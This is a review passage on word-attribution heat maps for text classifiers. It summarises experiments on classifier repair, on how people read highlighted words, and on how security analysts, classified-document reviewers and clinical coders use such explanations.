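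### Repairing a classifier with word evidence

The strongest evidence that people can act on word scores comes from FIND, the word-cloud system for convolutional networks described earlier. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, then used crowd workers' answers to disable about 14 of the 30 learned features, many of which had responded to people's names. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. One would expect removing a shortcut to lower the score slightly on familiar data and raise it more elsewhere.

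A second experiment used short biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the networks had learned to rely on gender. Disabling the features that workers judged irrelevant reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149.

The same procedure failed on abusive language, where the workers' choices increased gender bias on both test sets. Many word clouds mixed insults with words for women, as in "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept these features because they looked abusive. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. Bias fell on three of the four measures, and F1 fell by 4% and 1% on the two test sets. The annotator knew which flaw to remove, whereas the workers were judging whether the words suited the label. Human reviewers can therefore leave in place a shortcut made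 of plausible words, and may even strengthen it.

Idahl and colleagues proposed a benchmark for such repairs but did not carry any out, so their paper offers no evidence of gains. Wang and colleagues repaired classifiers without human reviewers by penalising high attribution scores on group words during training. With little loss of accuracy, this reduced several kinds of bias, especially differences between groups in how often the classifier missed hate speech. But it also made attention maps much worse at showing which predictions were still biased, although deletion scores and most gradient maps with the L2 norm still worked. A team that trains a classifier this way should audit it with a method other than the one used in training.

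### What an unremarkable map is worth

For someone who suspects nothing in particular, a single unremarkable map is almost no evidence that the classifier is sound. A reader catches a flaw only if the document contains the cue, the method ranks the cue highly, and the reader recognises it as a problem. If these have probabilities a, r and s, the chance of catching the flaw in n random maps is

1 − (1 − a·r·s)ⁿ.

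With a = 0.033 from the "movie" example and assumed values of r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the chance is about 1% for one map and 63% for a hundred. An analyst who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the classifier had such a flaw should lower that estimate to 19.8% after one clean map and 8.5% after a hundred. The revised estimates assume that a sound classifier never produces a suspicious map. If it sometimes does, a clean map is no more reassuring than calculated here, and a suspicious one is much weaker evidence of a flaw.

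The result is very different for an analyst who suspects a particular word and looks at a document that contains it, since a and s are then both 1. In the BERT tests on long film reviews, the gradient with the L2 norm ranked a single planted token first 99% of the time. At that rate, one map without the suspect word at the top would reduce a 20% suspicion to 0.25%. The averaged gradient ranked the token first only 41% of the time, so the same map would reduce the suspicion only to 13%. Both figures are optimistic, because real cues are subtler than planted ones.

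A heat map cannot show some flaws, such as reliance on an email's length or layout, or on the overlap between two passages. An analyst who sees sensible words highlighted can conclude only that this method, with these settings, gave its highest scores to sensible words in this document. The analyst would have to run the classifier on a shorter email, or on one without the footer, to find out whether it would give the same label.

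## How non-specialists read and use highlighted words

Even a perfectly faithful heat map can mislead, because readers still have to draw their own conclusions about the classifier from the highlighted words. Most of the evidence on how people draw these conclusions comes from students and crowd workers, and only some of it involves deep classifiers.

### Reading the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 crowd workers to read 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word shaded a lighter or darker red. For each sentence, they rated how important one of the words had been to a sentiment classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were in fact random and differed between workers, so any pattern in the 7,500 ratings that the colours didn't explain must have come from the readers or the sentences.

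Depth of colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because a long word gets a bigger patch of colour. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour justified, which suggests that people were partly reporting what would have mattered to them. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter.

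A second study used German sentences and a fact-checking task, with 25 participants. A third used real integrated gradients scores from a sentiment classifier, with 60 participants. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect.

| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of colour | yes | yes | yes |
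| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| How late in the session the sentence came | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |

Word length was the only distortion that appeared in all three studies. The effect of rank is also a concern because it means people judge a shade against its neighbours, so the same red looks more important in a pale sentence than in a dark one. Many tools also rescale the colours for each document, which gives analysts a second reason not to compare shades between emails.

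Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the third study. One used the ratings from the first study to darken words that people tend to underrate and lighten those they overrate. This stopped the ratings from drifting over the session, but it replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as strong. The other replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same space. It removed the effect of word length but not most of the others, and neither correction removed the effect of rank.

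These distortions are small compared with the effect of colour, so an analyst will usually notice the darkest word. They matter more when two words have similar scores, or when the important token looks trivial. If people dismiss a red full stop because they think punctuation shouldn't matter, they may dismiss evidence of a shortcut for the same reason.

### Predicting the classifier from highlighted words

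In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) tested whether highlights help people predict a classifier's output. The classifier was a small neural network, much shallower than a transformer, trained once on film reviews and once on newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. 445 crowd workers judged film reviews and 406 judged newsgroup messages. They saw a document with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed which label the network had given it, knowing that the network could be wrong. The table gives the share of correct guesses with ten highlighted words, averaged over the two labels.

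| Highlighted words | Film reviews, network right | Film reviews, network wrong | Newsgroups, network right | Newsgroups, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57% | 47% | 66% | 51% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 90% | 80% | 79% | 67% |
| One-word deletion | 92% | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Gradient | 91% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

People guessed the network's label much more accurately with real highlights than with random ones, including on documents that the network had mislabelled. Those documents are the better test, because people can't guess the network's label by judging the document themselves. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 86% with the gradient method's top ten words to 80% when Nguyen replaced two of the ten with random words, and to 65% when eight were random.

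Workers who saw random highlights scored strangely low. If they had ignored the colours and named the true sentiment of each film review, they should have matched nearly all of the network's correct labels, but they matched only 57%. Perhaps they read the coloured words instead of the review, or tried to outguess a system they knew to be fallible. No group saw the documents without highlights, so the random highlights could have lowered scores and made the real ones look more helpful than they were.

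Heat maps that scored well on deletion tests did not always make sense to people. The correlation between deletion scores and the workers' accuracy was moderate at best, and for one group of newsgroup messages it was opposite to the expected direction. In one case, the network confidently assigned an email from the atheism group to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting a few of these words changed the label, so the map did well on the deletion test. But most of them did not suggest Christianity to the workers, who read the email and guessed atheism.

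The highlights were also on the document whose label people had to guess, so they could reveal the label. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people only the three highest-scoring fragments in their justification experiment. Their classifier was a convolutional network. Across three tasks, 367 crowd workers judged product reviews, and 121 people who had degrees or were studying for them judged scientific abstracts. A confident guess scored 1 if it matched the network's label and −1 if it didn't.

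LIME averaged 0.69 on product reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, while random words averaged 0.06 and 0.07. On texts that the network had confidently mislabelled, LIME still scored 0.64 in both tasks, which means its fragments led people to the same wrong answer as the network. This is useful to a developer trying to learn why the network made a mistake, but it could mislead an analyst deciding whether to accept the label.

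In another task, participants used highlights to pick the better of two networks. On product reviews, the best method scored 0.07 and random words scored 0.02, a difference that could easily be chance. On abstracts, phrases chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.12, compared with −0.12 for random phrases, but they helped only when both networks had labelled the text correctly. People picked the better classifier in the earlier LIME experiment, but the worse classifier in that experiment relied on obviously irrelevant words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that participants tended to prefer the explanation with more highlighted text, although the amount of highlighting has nothing to do with the network's quality.

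A simulatability test on new texts is stricter. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one with 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The text classifier was a recurrent neural network that judged single sentences from film reviews with 81% accuracy. For comparison, another network predicted people's incomes from a table of facts about them. The main test had four steps:

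1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the network's predictions.
2. They predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. The network got half of the cases wrong, so nobody could do well just by naming the true label. In a second test, participants saw a sentence with the network's prediction and had to say what the network would predict for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

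The table combines the two tests, and its ranges are 95% confidence intervals. LIME's explanations listed five words with their weights, so participants saw the information a heat map would show, but as numbers.

| | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 62.7% | +1.0 points (−8.6 to +10.6) |
| Income table | 70.7% | +11.3 points (+2.4 to +20.1) |

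LIME clearly helped with the table but not with text. None of the other four kinds of explanation, including one that combined several methods, produced a significant gain on text either. The wide interval means LIME could still have a useful or harmful effect on text. Some participants also said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. An analyst who sees hundreds of maps might learn more, but nobody in this experiment had that much practice.

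One sentence in the second test shows why word scores may not help. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's five words all had weights below 0.04, while the constant in its weighted sum was 0.91. Changing three of those words switched the network's label to negative. The weights gave no indication that this would happen, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the explanation methods were right.

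People also couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, but participants who gave explanations higher ratings were not reliably better at predicting the model's output. A company that surveys its moderators about a new highlighting tool could therefore get high ratings for heat maps that don't help them.

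### Words that seem to point the wrong way

Some words predict a label that people would not expect. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studied such words in Amazon reviews. "Problems" suggests a favourable review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" suggests an unfavourable one because people mostly mention fit when a part didn't fit. The classifiers were logistic regressions, not deep networks, so their word weights were exact. Removing one of these words from the classifier significantly reduced its accuracy on new reviews.

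The researchers divided 300 crowd workers among six versions of an interface. Those who saw only the word judged its direction correctly 50% of the time. 25% of their answers both got the direction right and agreed that the classifier should treat the word as strong evidence. Guessing would produce the same figures. The researchers chose these words because they are counterintuitive, so people would do much better on ordinary ones.

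A pie chart showing how often the word occurs in positive and negative reviews improved both figures. The chart gives roughly the same information as a signed heat map, which shows the direction of a word's effect but not the reason for it. People who saw only the chart had trouble giving examples of how the word could support the label, and they found the tool no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no tool did. The best results came from combining the chart with real reviews or with common phrases such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes".

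This complicates the search for flaws. A developer who sees "problems" highlighted in the colour for "positive" may mistake valid evidence for a shortcut and remove it. The map can't show which it is, but examples from the training data might. A tool could use a language model to decide when to show these examples, because a language model's estimates of which words people would find positive or negative had a correlation of 0.91 with human judgements over 600 words.

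### Deciding with a label, a map or both

Most analysts use a classifier to make decisions, not to predict what it will do. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) measured the effects of the predicted label and the heat map separately. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or had been written by people paid to invent a stay. The classifier was a linear support vector machine rather than a deep network. It used single words as features and was 87% accurate. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each. The heat map highlighted ten words in shades of blue but did not show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

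| What people saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and label | 61.9% |
| Review, label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, label and heat map | 72.5% |
| Review, label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw the heat map without the label did slightly better than those who saw only the review, but significantly worse than those who saw only the label. Adding the map to the label raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points, while adding a statement of the classifier's accuracy instead raised it by 12.7 points. Since that statement contains no information about any particular review, the gain from the map may not be strong support for heat maps.

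Both additions worked mainly by persuading people to accept the label. People followed the label 78.7% of the time with the real heat map and 73.4% of the time with a heat map of random words. Even the random map, whose highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's decision, made people follow the label more often than they did when shown the label alone. The real map was significantly more persuasive than the random one, so its highlighted words did carry some useful information.

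The published figures also allow a rough calculation of how well people told right labels from wrong ones. Let a be the share of correct labels that they accepted and b the share of wrong labels. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong label gives the right one:

followed the label: 0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787

answered correctly: 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

Solving these gives a ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 0.74, so people who saw the map accepted 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They barely distinguished between the two, which agrees with Lai and Tan, who found no significant difference between these rates in this condition. Their accuracy rose because the classifier was usually right. If the classifier had been right 60% of the time and they had accepted labels at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 58%.

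The workers and the classifier together never did better than the classifier alone. The best group reached 74.6% accuracy, while accepting every label would have given 87%. To beat the classifier, people would have to reject a wrong label at least 6.7 times as often as a correct one (0.87 divided by 0.13), because correct labels are that much more common. With the heat map, they rejected wrong labels only about 1.3 times as often. The required ratio rises with the classifier's accuracy, reaching 32 at 97%.

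People were just as undiscriminating about stated accuracy. When told, falsely, that the classifier was 50% accurate, they still followed its labels more often than when they were given no figure. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered the rate at which they followed the labels by about ten points, which eliminated the increase. A tool that displays an accuracy percentage should probably also express it this way.

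In an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, people judged a deep network's uncertain predictions from the label and text fragments, without seeing the full document. On product reviews, they mostly followed the label. Whichever method chose the fragments, the average score was about 0.5 or more when the label was right and −0.4 or lower when it was wrong. Random words did about as well overall as the best method, 0.05 against 0.10. On abstracts, relevance propagation with whole phrases did better, scoring 0.17 against 0.02 for random phrases, but it too scored below zero when the network was wrong.

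### Maps of a deep model against maps of a simple one

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) again used the hotel reviews, this time to compare highlights from the linear classifier and BERT. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%), which was a reason to expect its highlights to help more. The experiment divided 480 crowd workers into six groups. Each group saw ten highlighted words from the linear classifier, from LIME applied to BERT, or from BERT's attention weights. Half the workers first went through ten practice examples, and nobody saw the predicted label while making the final judgements.

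Accuracy was highest with the linear classifier's highlights, lower with LIME and lowest with attention, and all of these differences were significant. The practice examples helped with every kind of highlight, but even the best group reached only about 70%. The ranking is the most direct evidence in these studies that a deep classifier's maps can be less useful to people than a simpler classifier's, even when the deep classifier makes fewer mistakes.

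The reason is less certain. The linear classifier's map shows its actual weights, while LIME only approximates BERT. BERT may also use combinations of words that ten separate highlights can't convey. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The attention result has a further problem. Attention weights have no sign, and those highlights were all one colour, whereas the other two maps used red for words that suggested a deceptive review and green for words that suggested a genuine one.

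In another of their experiments, with 480 different people who had all completed a tutorial, showing the sign of each word's contribution made a large difference. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy, but red and green ones raised it from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the predicted label to the red and green highlights brought no further significant gain. However, a signed map already partly contains the label, because anyone who counts the colours can usually recover it. In one of the example reviews, seven of the ten words were red and three were green, and the classifier's label was "deceptive". The result therefore doesn't show that people can do without the label. The 2019 experiment used blue highlights, which separate the effect of the map from that of the label more cleanly, and there the label had a much larger effect.

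Lai and colleagues also counted how many people did better than the classifier on the 20 reviews they each judged. With signed highlights, 26 of 320 did, compared with 2 of 480 in an earlier experiment without highlights during the test. This is some evidence that people and classifiers can complement each other. But with only 20 reviews each, a few people would beat the classifier by luck, and the average person still did far worse than it.

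Interviews with 16 engineering students help explain why the gains were limited. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive, and they made up reasons so they could remember the words. For example, "Chicago" counts as evidence of deception because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it, but the highlight alone doesn't show this. Students who had also read a short list of general rules, such as "genuine reviews contain more spatial detail", tried to apply the rules but found them hard to remember.

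### Trust in right and wrong labels

Deceptive hotel reviews are unusual because people can hardly judge them without help. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to decide whether tweets are offensive, which they can do themselves. The 286 participants whose answers counted were divided among nine conditions. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's labels. The researchers recorded how often people changed their answers.

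The first classifier was a convolutional network with 97% accuracy, and the second was a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately weakened to 76%. The third was the convolutional network trained on reversed labels, so it was nearly always wrong. Each came with four faithfully chosen highlighted words per tweet, four random ones, or none. The faithful words alone were enough to reproduce at least 97% of each classifier's labels. The table omits the reversed classifier and gives changes as a share of the opportunities for each kind of change.

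| Classifier | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Changed to a correct label | Changed to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% accurate | random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 97% accurate | none | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% accurate | faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% accurate | random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% accurate | none | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |

Faithful highlights increased over-reliance on the accurate network. People gave up a correct answer for the network's wrong one in 36% of cases, compared with 6% without highlights. Highlights increased the benefit from its correct labels much less, from 26% to 32%. People also said they trusted the network less with highlights, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the over-reliance.

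This finding is uncertain because each person saw at most about one mistake by the accurate network. With about 32 people in each condition, 36% is roughly a dozen changed answers and 6% is about two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable. With the weaker classifier, which made three or four mistakes per person, highlights had almost no effect on how often people accepted a wrong label. People distrusted the reversed classifier with or without highlights.

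Random highlights had a different effect here than in the hotel experiment. With the 76% classifier, they reduced stated trust, and people corrected their own answers against the classifier's wrong label in 19% of opportunities, compared with 5% without highlights. This is probably because people know what an offensive tweet looks like, so when the tool highlights "the" and "Tuesday", they can see that the explanation is poor and become more suspicious. Few people know what a fake hotel review looks like, so almost any highlighted word can seem like a clue.

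If that is right, a heat map helps a reader question a label only when the reader already knows which words should matter. A fact-checker may know this for a familiar topic but not for a claim about an obscure chemical. Crowd workers spend only minutes on a task and face no consequences for a mistake, so professionals could behave differently. The newest deep classifier in these experiments is BERT, and none of the experiments tested how people read highlights from a current large language model. Such a model would probably make fewer mistakes, which would give its users less practice at spotting them.

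## Studies of analysts at work

Professional analysts know which words should matter in their own documents, so a misleading heat map ought to fool them less often than it fools crowd workers. The closest test of this comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Technical experts there decide whether documents contain classified information by checking each one against a guide that lists the rules, and a single missed document could release a secret.

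### Reviewers of classified documents

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments with these reviewers. In the first, 14 of them judged 24 excerpts of about ten lines each, all concerning one weapon system. Sixteen of the excerpts were classified. Half of the 24 came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The reviewers knew that the final decision was theirs.

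The suggestions came in two styles, each based on a different program. One program used machine learning on terms that distinguish classified from unclassified documents. Its screen showed a list of terms, highlighted terms in the text, and a score above or below 0.5. The other matched the text against the rules in the guide. Its screen listed any rules that applied and highlighted the related terms.

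Overall, reviewers told classified from unclassified excerpts better with correct suggestions than with none, and worse with wrong ones. The most dangerous mistake is an "unclassified" label on a classified text, and here the two styles had different results:

| Style of the wrong "unclassified" suggestion | What the reviewer saw with the label | Change in detection compared with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
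| Machine learning | term list, highlighted terms, score below 0.5 | −25% |
| Rule-based | no rules, no highlighted terms | no significant change |

For security reasons, Stites and colleagues published only relative changes. If reviewers normally caught 80% of the classified excerpts, for example, a 25% drop would mean they caught 60%.

Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with more information. This may be right, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of highlighting, because the two kinds of wrong suggestion imitated different programs and the more detailed kind also included a score and a list of terms. The paper reports a significant drop from the baseline for one kind and not for the other, which doesn't establish that the two differed from each other. If each kind supplied half of the wrong suggestions, each reviewer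 saw only two with highlights on classified excerpts, or 28 judgements in all. The drop has a p-value of about 0.017, which misses the 0.008 threshold that a strict correction for comparing six kinds of suggestion with the baseline would set.

The researchers chose the wrong labels themselves and showed them to reviewers with the term list and highlighting from the correct decision, so the highlights did not truly explain the wrong labels either. A real map of a mistaken "unclassified" label would show what led the program to its mistake. The experiment is therefore evidence about how persuasive highlighted terms can be, but it did not test what happens when a faithful map accompanies a real error.

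An earlier Sandia experiment makes the persuasive effect more believable. In *Sage Advice?* (2021), Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues asked people to judge from an email's metadata whether it was spam, and always showed them a model's prediction. When the model missed a spam email, people were more likely to accept its answer if it came with more explanation. Showing seven features instead of three made no difference to overall accuracy, nor did showing their scores in a graph instead of a table. People's trust in the model affected their decisions most. Not all the participants were security analysts, and the explanations scored metadata rather than words.

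Suggestions that wrongly labeled an unclassified excerpt "classified" did less damage. The reviewers' accuracy did not fall significantly, but they took longer to reach the right answer. Stites and colleagues think they were reading closely to make sure that nothing sensitive was there. A wrong "unclassified" label gives reviewers no such reason to reread the excerpt.

The second experiment was closer to real work. Seven reviewers read complete documents of 1 to 113 pages, half of them with suggestions from the rule-based program alone. The classification guide appeared beside the text with a tick against each rule the program had applied. Clicking a note took the reviewer to the passage that had triggered the rule. Reviewers could also tick or untick rules and see how the suggested classification changed.

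| Suggestion for a classified document | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +100% (+43% to +157%) | −42% |
| Wrong | +14% (−85% to +113%) | −10% |

Correct suggestions doubled the reviewers' accuracy and saved a lot of time. They had saved no time on the short excerpts, perhaps because the extra information took as long to read as the text. In a long document, a reviewer can use the highlights to go straight to the sensitive pages.

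Wrong suggestions did no clear harm, and Stites and colleagues suggest that the interactive guide may have helped reviewers overcome them. There are too few data to tell. Each reviewer could see no more than two wrong suggestions, for a maximum of 14 judgements in total, and the confidence interval includes both severe harm and a large improvement. The documents with correct suggestions also differed from those with wrong ones, because the program chose the labels itself this time. Help may be easy to use on the same documents that the program handles well.

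Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly overruled one. A supervisor who rechecked only low-confidence decisions would therefore tend to review the correct ones and miss the leaks.

### Highlighted source code at Lincoln Laboratory

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. Unlike the two Sandia experiments, the project showed reviewers the real attributions of a deep classifier. A neural network predicted whether each file of Python source code implemented machine learning, so that security analysts would know which software might need extra testing. The researchers used both LIME and SHAP to highlight the words that supported or contradicted the prediction. They then demonstrated the tool repeatedly to the people who had commissioned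 it and to people representative of the analysts who would use it.

The maps did prompt useful questions. One user asked whether the network should be using words like "def" and "print", which occur in all kinds of Python programs and have no special connection with machine learning. Heat maps are supposed to raise this kind of doubt, and nobody had planted these words as a test. But the paper reports no follow-up, such as removing the words and running the network again, so it isn't known whether the network depended on them.

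The project's example screen suggests another flaw. The network gave an 87.4% probability of implementing machine learning to a file called "uses_np_no_ml.py", a name that suggests the program uses the numerical library numpy but no machine learning. Suh and colleagues mention that the maps revealed "numpy" as a reason for positive predictions. A developer who knew both facts could suspect that the network was using the word as a shortcut, but an analyst who saw "numpy" highlighted in a single file could easily take it for good evidence, since machine learning programs do use the library.

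The biggest problem was that the SHAP map sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the label while the LIME map marked the same word as strong evidence against it. Suh and colleagues had hoped that two methods would be more robust than one, but the contradictions confused the users, and the researchers suspect that such conflicts make people distrust the network itself. An analyst who sees one cannot tell whether the network or the explanation is unreliable.

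Analysts also had trouble distinguishing the explanation from the network. Once the researchers had explained the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the network and correct its mistakes without human help. Someone who believes this has little reason to report a suspicious highlight. Analysts also found it burdensome to inspect coloured words file by file, and asked for higher-level explanations that would interrupt their work less.

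These are impressions from demonstrations, and Suh and colleagues say they had not yet done a formal evaluation. They don't give the number of participants and did not measure anyone's decisions. They report that explanations of any kind made people more confident in using AI and count this as a benefit, but the Sandia results show why confidence alone isn't a good sign.

### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

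In experiments and demonstrations, analysts are shown the explanation, but at work they have to decide whether it is worth opening. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports what happened when Sandia added an explanation tool to a live security system. A team of 11 analysts took turns judging whether files that a classifier had examined, such as PDFs, were malicious. The tool listed the ten features that had most influenced the classifier's prediction, with red bars for "malicious" and green bars for "benign". It used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, so the study did not involve a deep classifier or a heat map of text.

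The researchers recorded clicks in the background for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for closer investigation. They opened the older explanations for two of the nine alerts promoted before the tool arrived, and the new ones for two of the eight promoted afterwards.

According to the paper, the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the log records only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. They agreed in 15 of the 16 cases in which the classifier gave a definite answer. Investigations in which somebody opened an explanation lasted 85 minutes on average before the change and 724 minutes after it, but each average comes from two cases, and one of the later cases stayed open for almost a day. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust.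 The study is good evidence that these analysts didn't use the tool, but it provides almost no evidence about whether using it would have helped them.

Some analysts did not use the explanations, partly because of where they appeared. The classifier's label was on the analysts' main screen, but the explanation was in a folding menu in a different program. Some analysts missed the researchers' one-day training session and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool. The features also had names like "pdf text keyword view", and nothing on the screen linked them to the part of the PDF that had triggered them. A heat map would avoid this last problem because it marks the words in the document itself.

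A better location might not have been enough, because the analysts' job is to judge the file, not the classifier. Other software deals with obvious malware automatically, so the files that reach a person are often ones on which several accurate detectors disagree. The analyst can open the file, look up where it came from and compare it with earlier incidents, which is usually quicker than working out why one detector reacted as it did. A moderator can also check a short post directly by reading it in five seconds, but a reviewer with a 113-page document has no such quick check.

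Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintain the classifier, and they were much more interested. Their work includes finding wrong predictions, determining the right answers and adding those cases to the training data. They wanted the tool to show how certain the prediction was, define each feature, display the evidence behind it and find similar cases. This fits the earlier finding that developers have more use for attribution scores than people who judge one document at a time do.

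The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, although the analysts usually agreed with the model. If an analyst simply accepts a wrong label from the model and a maintainer then uses that decision as the correct answer for retraining, the model's mistake becomes part of its training data. The maintainers sometimes repeat the analysis themselves, which would catch some of these mistakes.

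### What security analysts ask for

Security analysts in other organisations describe similar priorities. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks, and interviewed 24. The survey included screenshots of dashboards with feature scores, confidence levels and attack timelines. Some interviewees also judged explanations a language model wrote for realistic alerts.

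Most analysts wanted a short summary and a recommended action first. They rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature contributions when first sorting alerts. More senior analysts, who investigate fewer cases in greater depth, wanted to see more of how the model worked. Analysts who write reports also wanted a record of which model version had produced an explanation and when. Without that record, a heat map would be hard to defend months later, after the classifier had changed.

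In one example from the paper, a log entry records a failed password for the user "admin" from a certain address. LIME would highlight words such as "failed password" and "admin", which an analyst would notice anyway. Rastogi and colleagues propose an explanation that adds that the same address has tried to log in to other machines and that the attempts match a known attack campaign. Neither fact is in the log entry, so even a perfectly faithful attribution method couldn't highlight it.

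Participants were also willing to accept less accurate models if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases. This reasoning leaves out the other 40%, in which the analyst may follow a false lead or dismiss a real attack.

The study is useful on preferences, but it didn't measure decisions. The researchers recruited participants partly by asking respondents to pass the survey on, which favours well-connected people. The paper also reports that analysts averaged 3.3 minutes per alert with the proposed system and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations. It doesn't report how many analysts took part in that test or who they were, so the figures deserve little weight. Preferences can also mislead, as the students' ratings of LIME did in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

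A survey of research on alert screening, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), identifies the same practical barriers Sandia met. Explanations are poorly integrated with analysts' other tools, their format doesn't match the concepts analysts work with, and computing them slows down live investigations.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) did measure decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

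| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| "What would change the answer" | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The third type showed analysts, for example, that the alert would have lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. Some versions had sliders for trying out other values. This resembles striking out a word and running the classifier again. The third type significantly improved accuracy over the confidence display and the written reason alone, but it took the most effort. The novices tended to trust written reasons too readily.

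None of the four conditions used highlighting, and nobody judged alerts without an explanation. The recommendations came from a fixed template, not from a trained classifier, so the study didn't test whether explanations were faithful to a model. Rajhans, who works for a security company, calls the design advice preliminary because the sample is small.

### Clinical coders

Clinical coders read patients' records and assign standard diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. Their work is document classification with thousands of possible labels, and it has been studied in longer trials than security work has. Dai, Wang and colleagues developed two deep models at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, to suggest codes (*Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, 2024). They chose one, a hierarchical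 attention network, largely because its attention weights could highlight important words and sentences, which they expected to strengthen users' trust.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested that network in a 13-week randomised trial at the same hospital, reported in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*. Ten professional coders rotated weekly between working unaided and working with one of three models. The analysis covers 10,688 discharge summaries. The F1 scores in the table are for the models alone on the trial's records.

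| Model | Highlighted terms | F1 | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention network | yes | 0.22 | least | lowest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | no | 0.53 | most | middle |
| BioMistral | no | 0.75 | second most | highest |

Coders worked significantly faster with each of the three models than unaided. The model with highlights did worst on both time and satisfaction, but its suggestions were also far less accurate, so the trial can't show whether the highlights helped or hurt. Any help they gave didn't make up for the poor suggestions. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, because PubMedGPT-2 saved more time than the more accurate BioMistral.

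Weekly rotation may also have mixed the effect of each model with changes in workload, and a national change to the coding system ended the trial before the rotation was complete. Dai and colleagues say that the coders maintained their accuracy, but they analysed only time and satisfaction in detail, and neither measures how often a coder accepted a wrong code because of a highlighted term.

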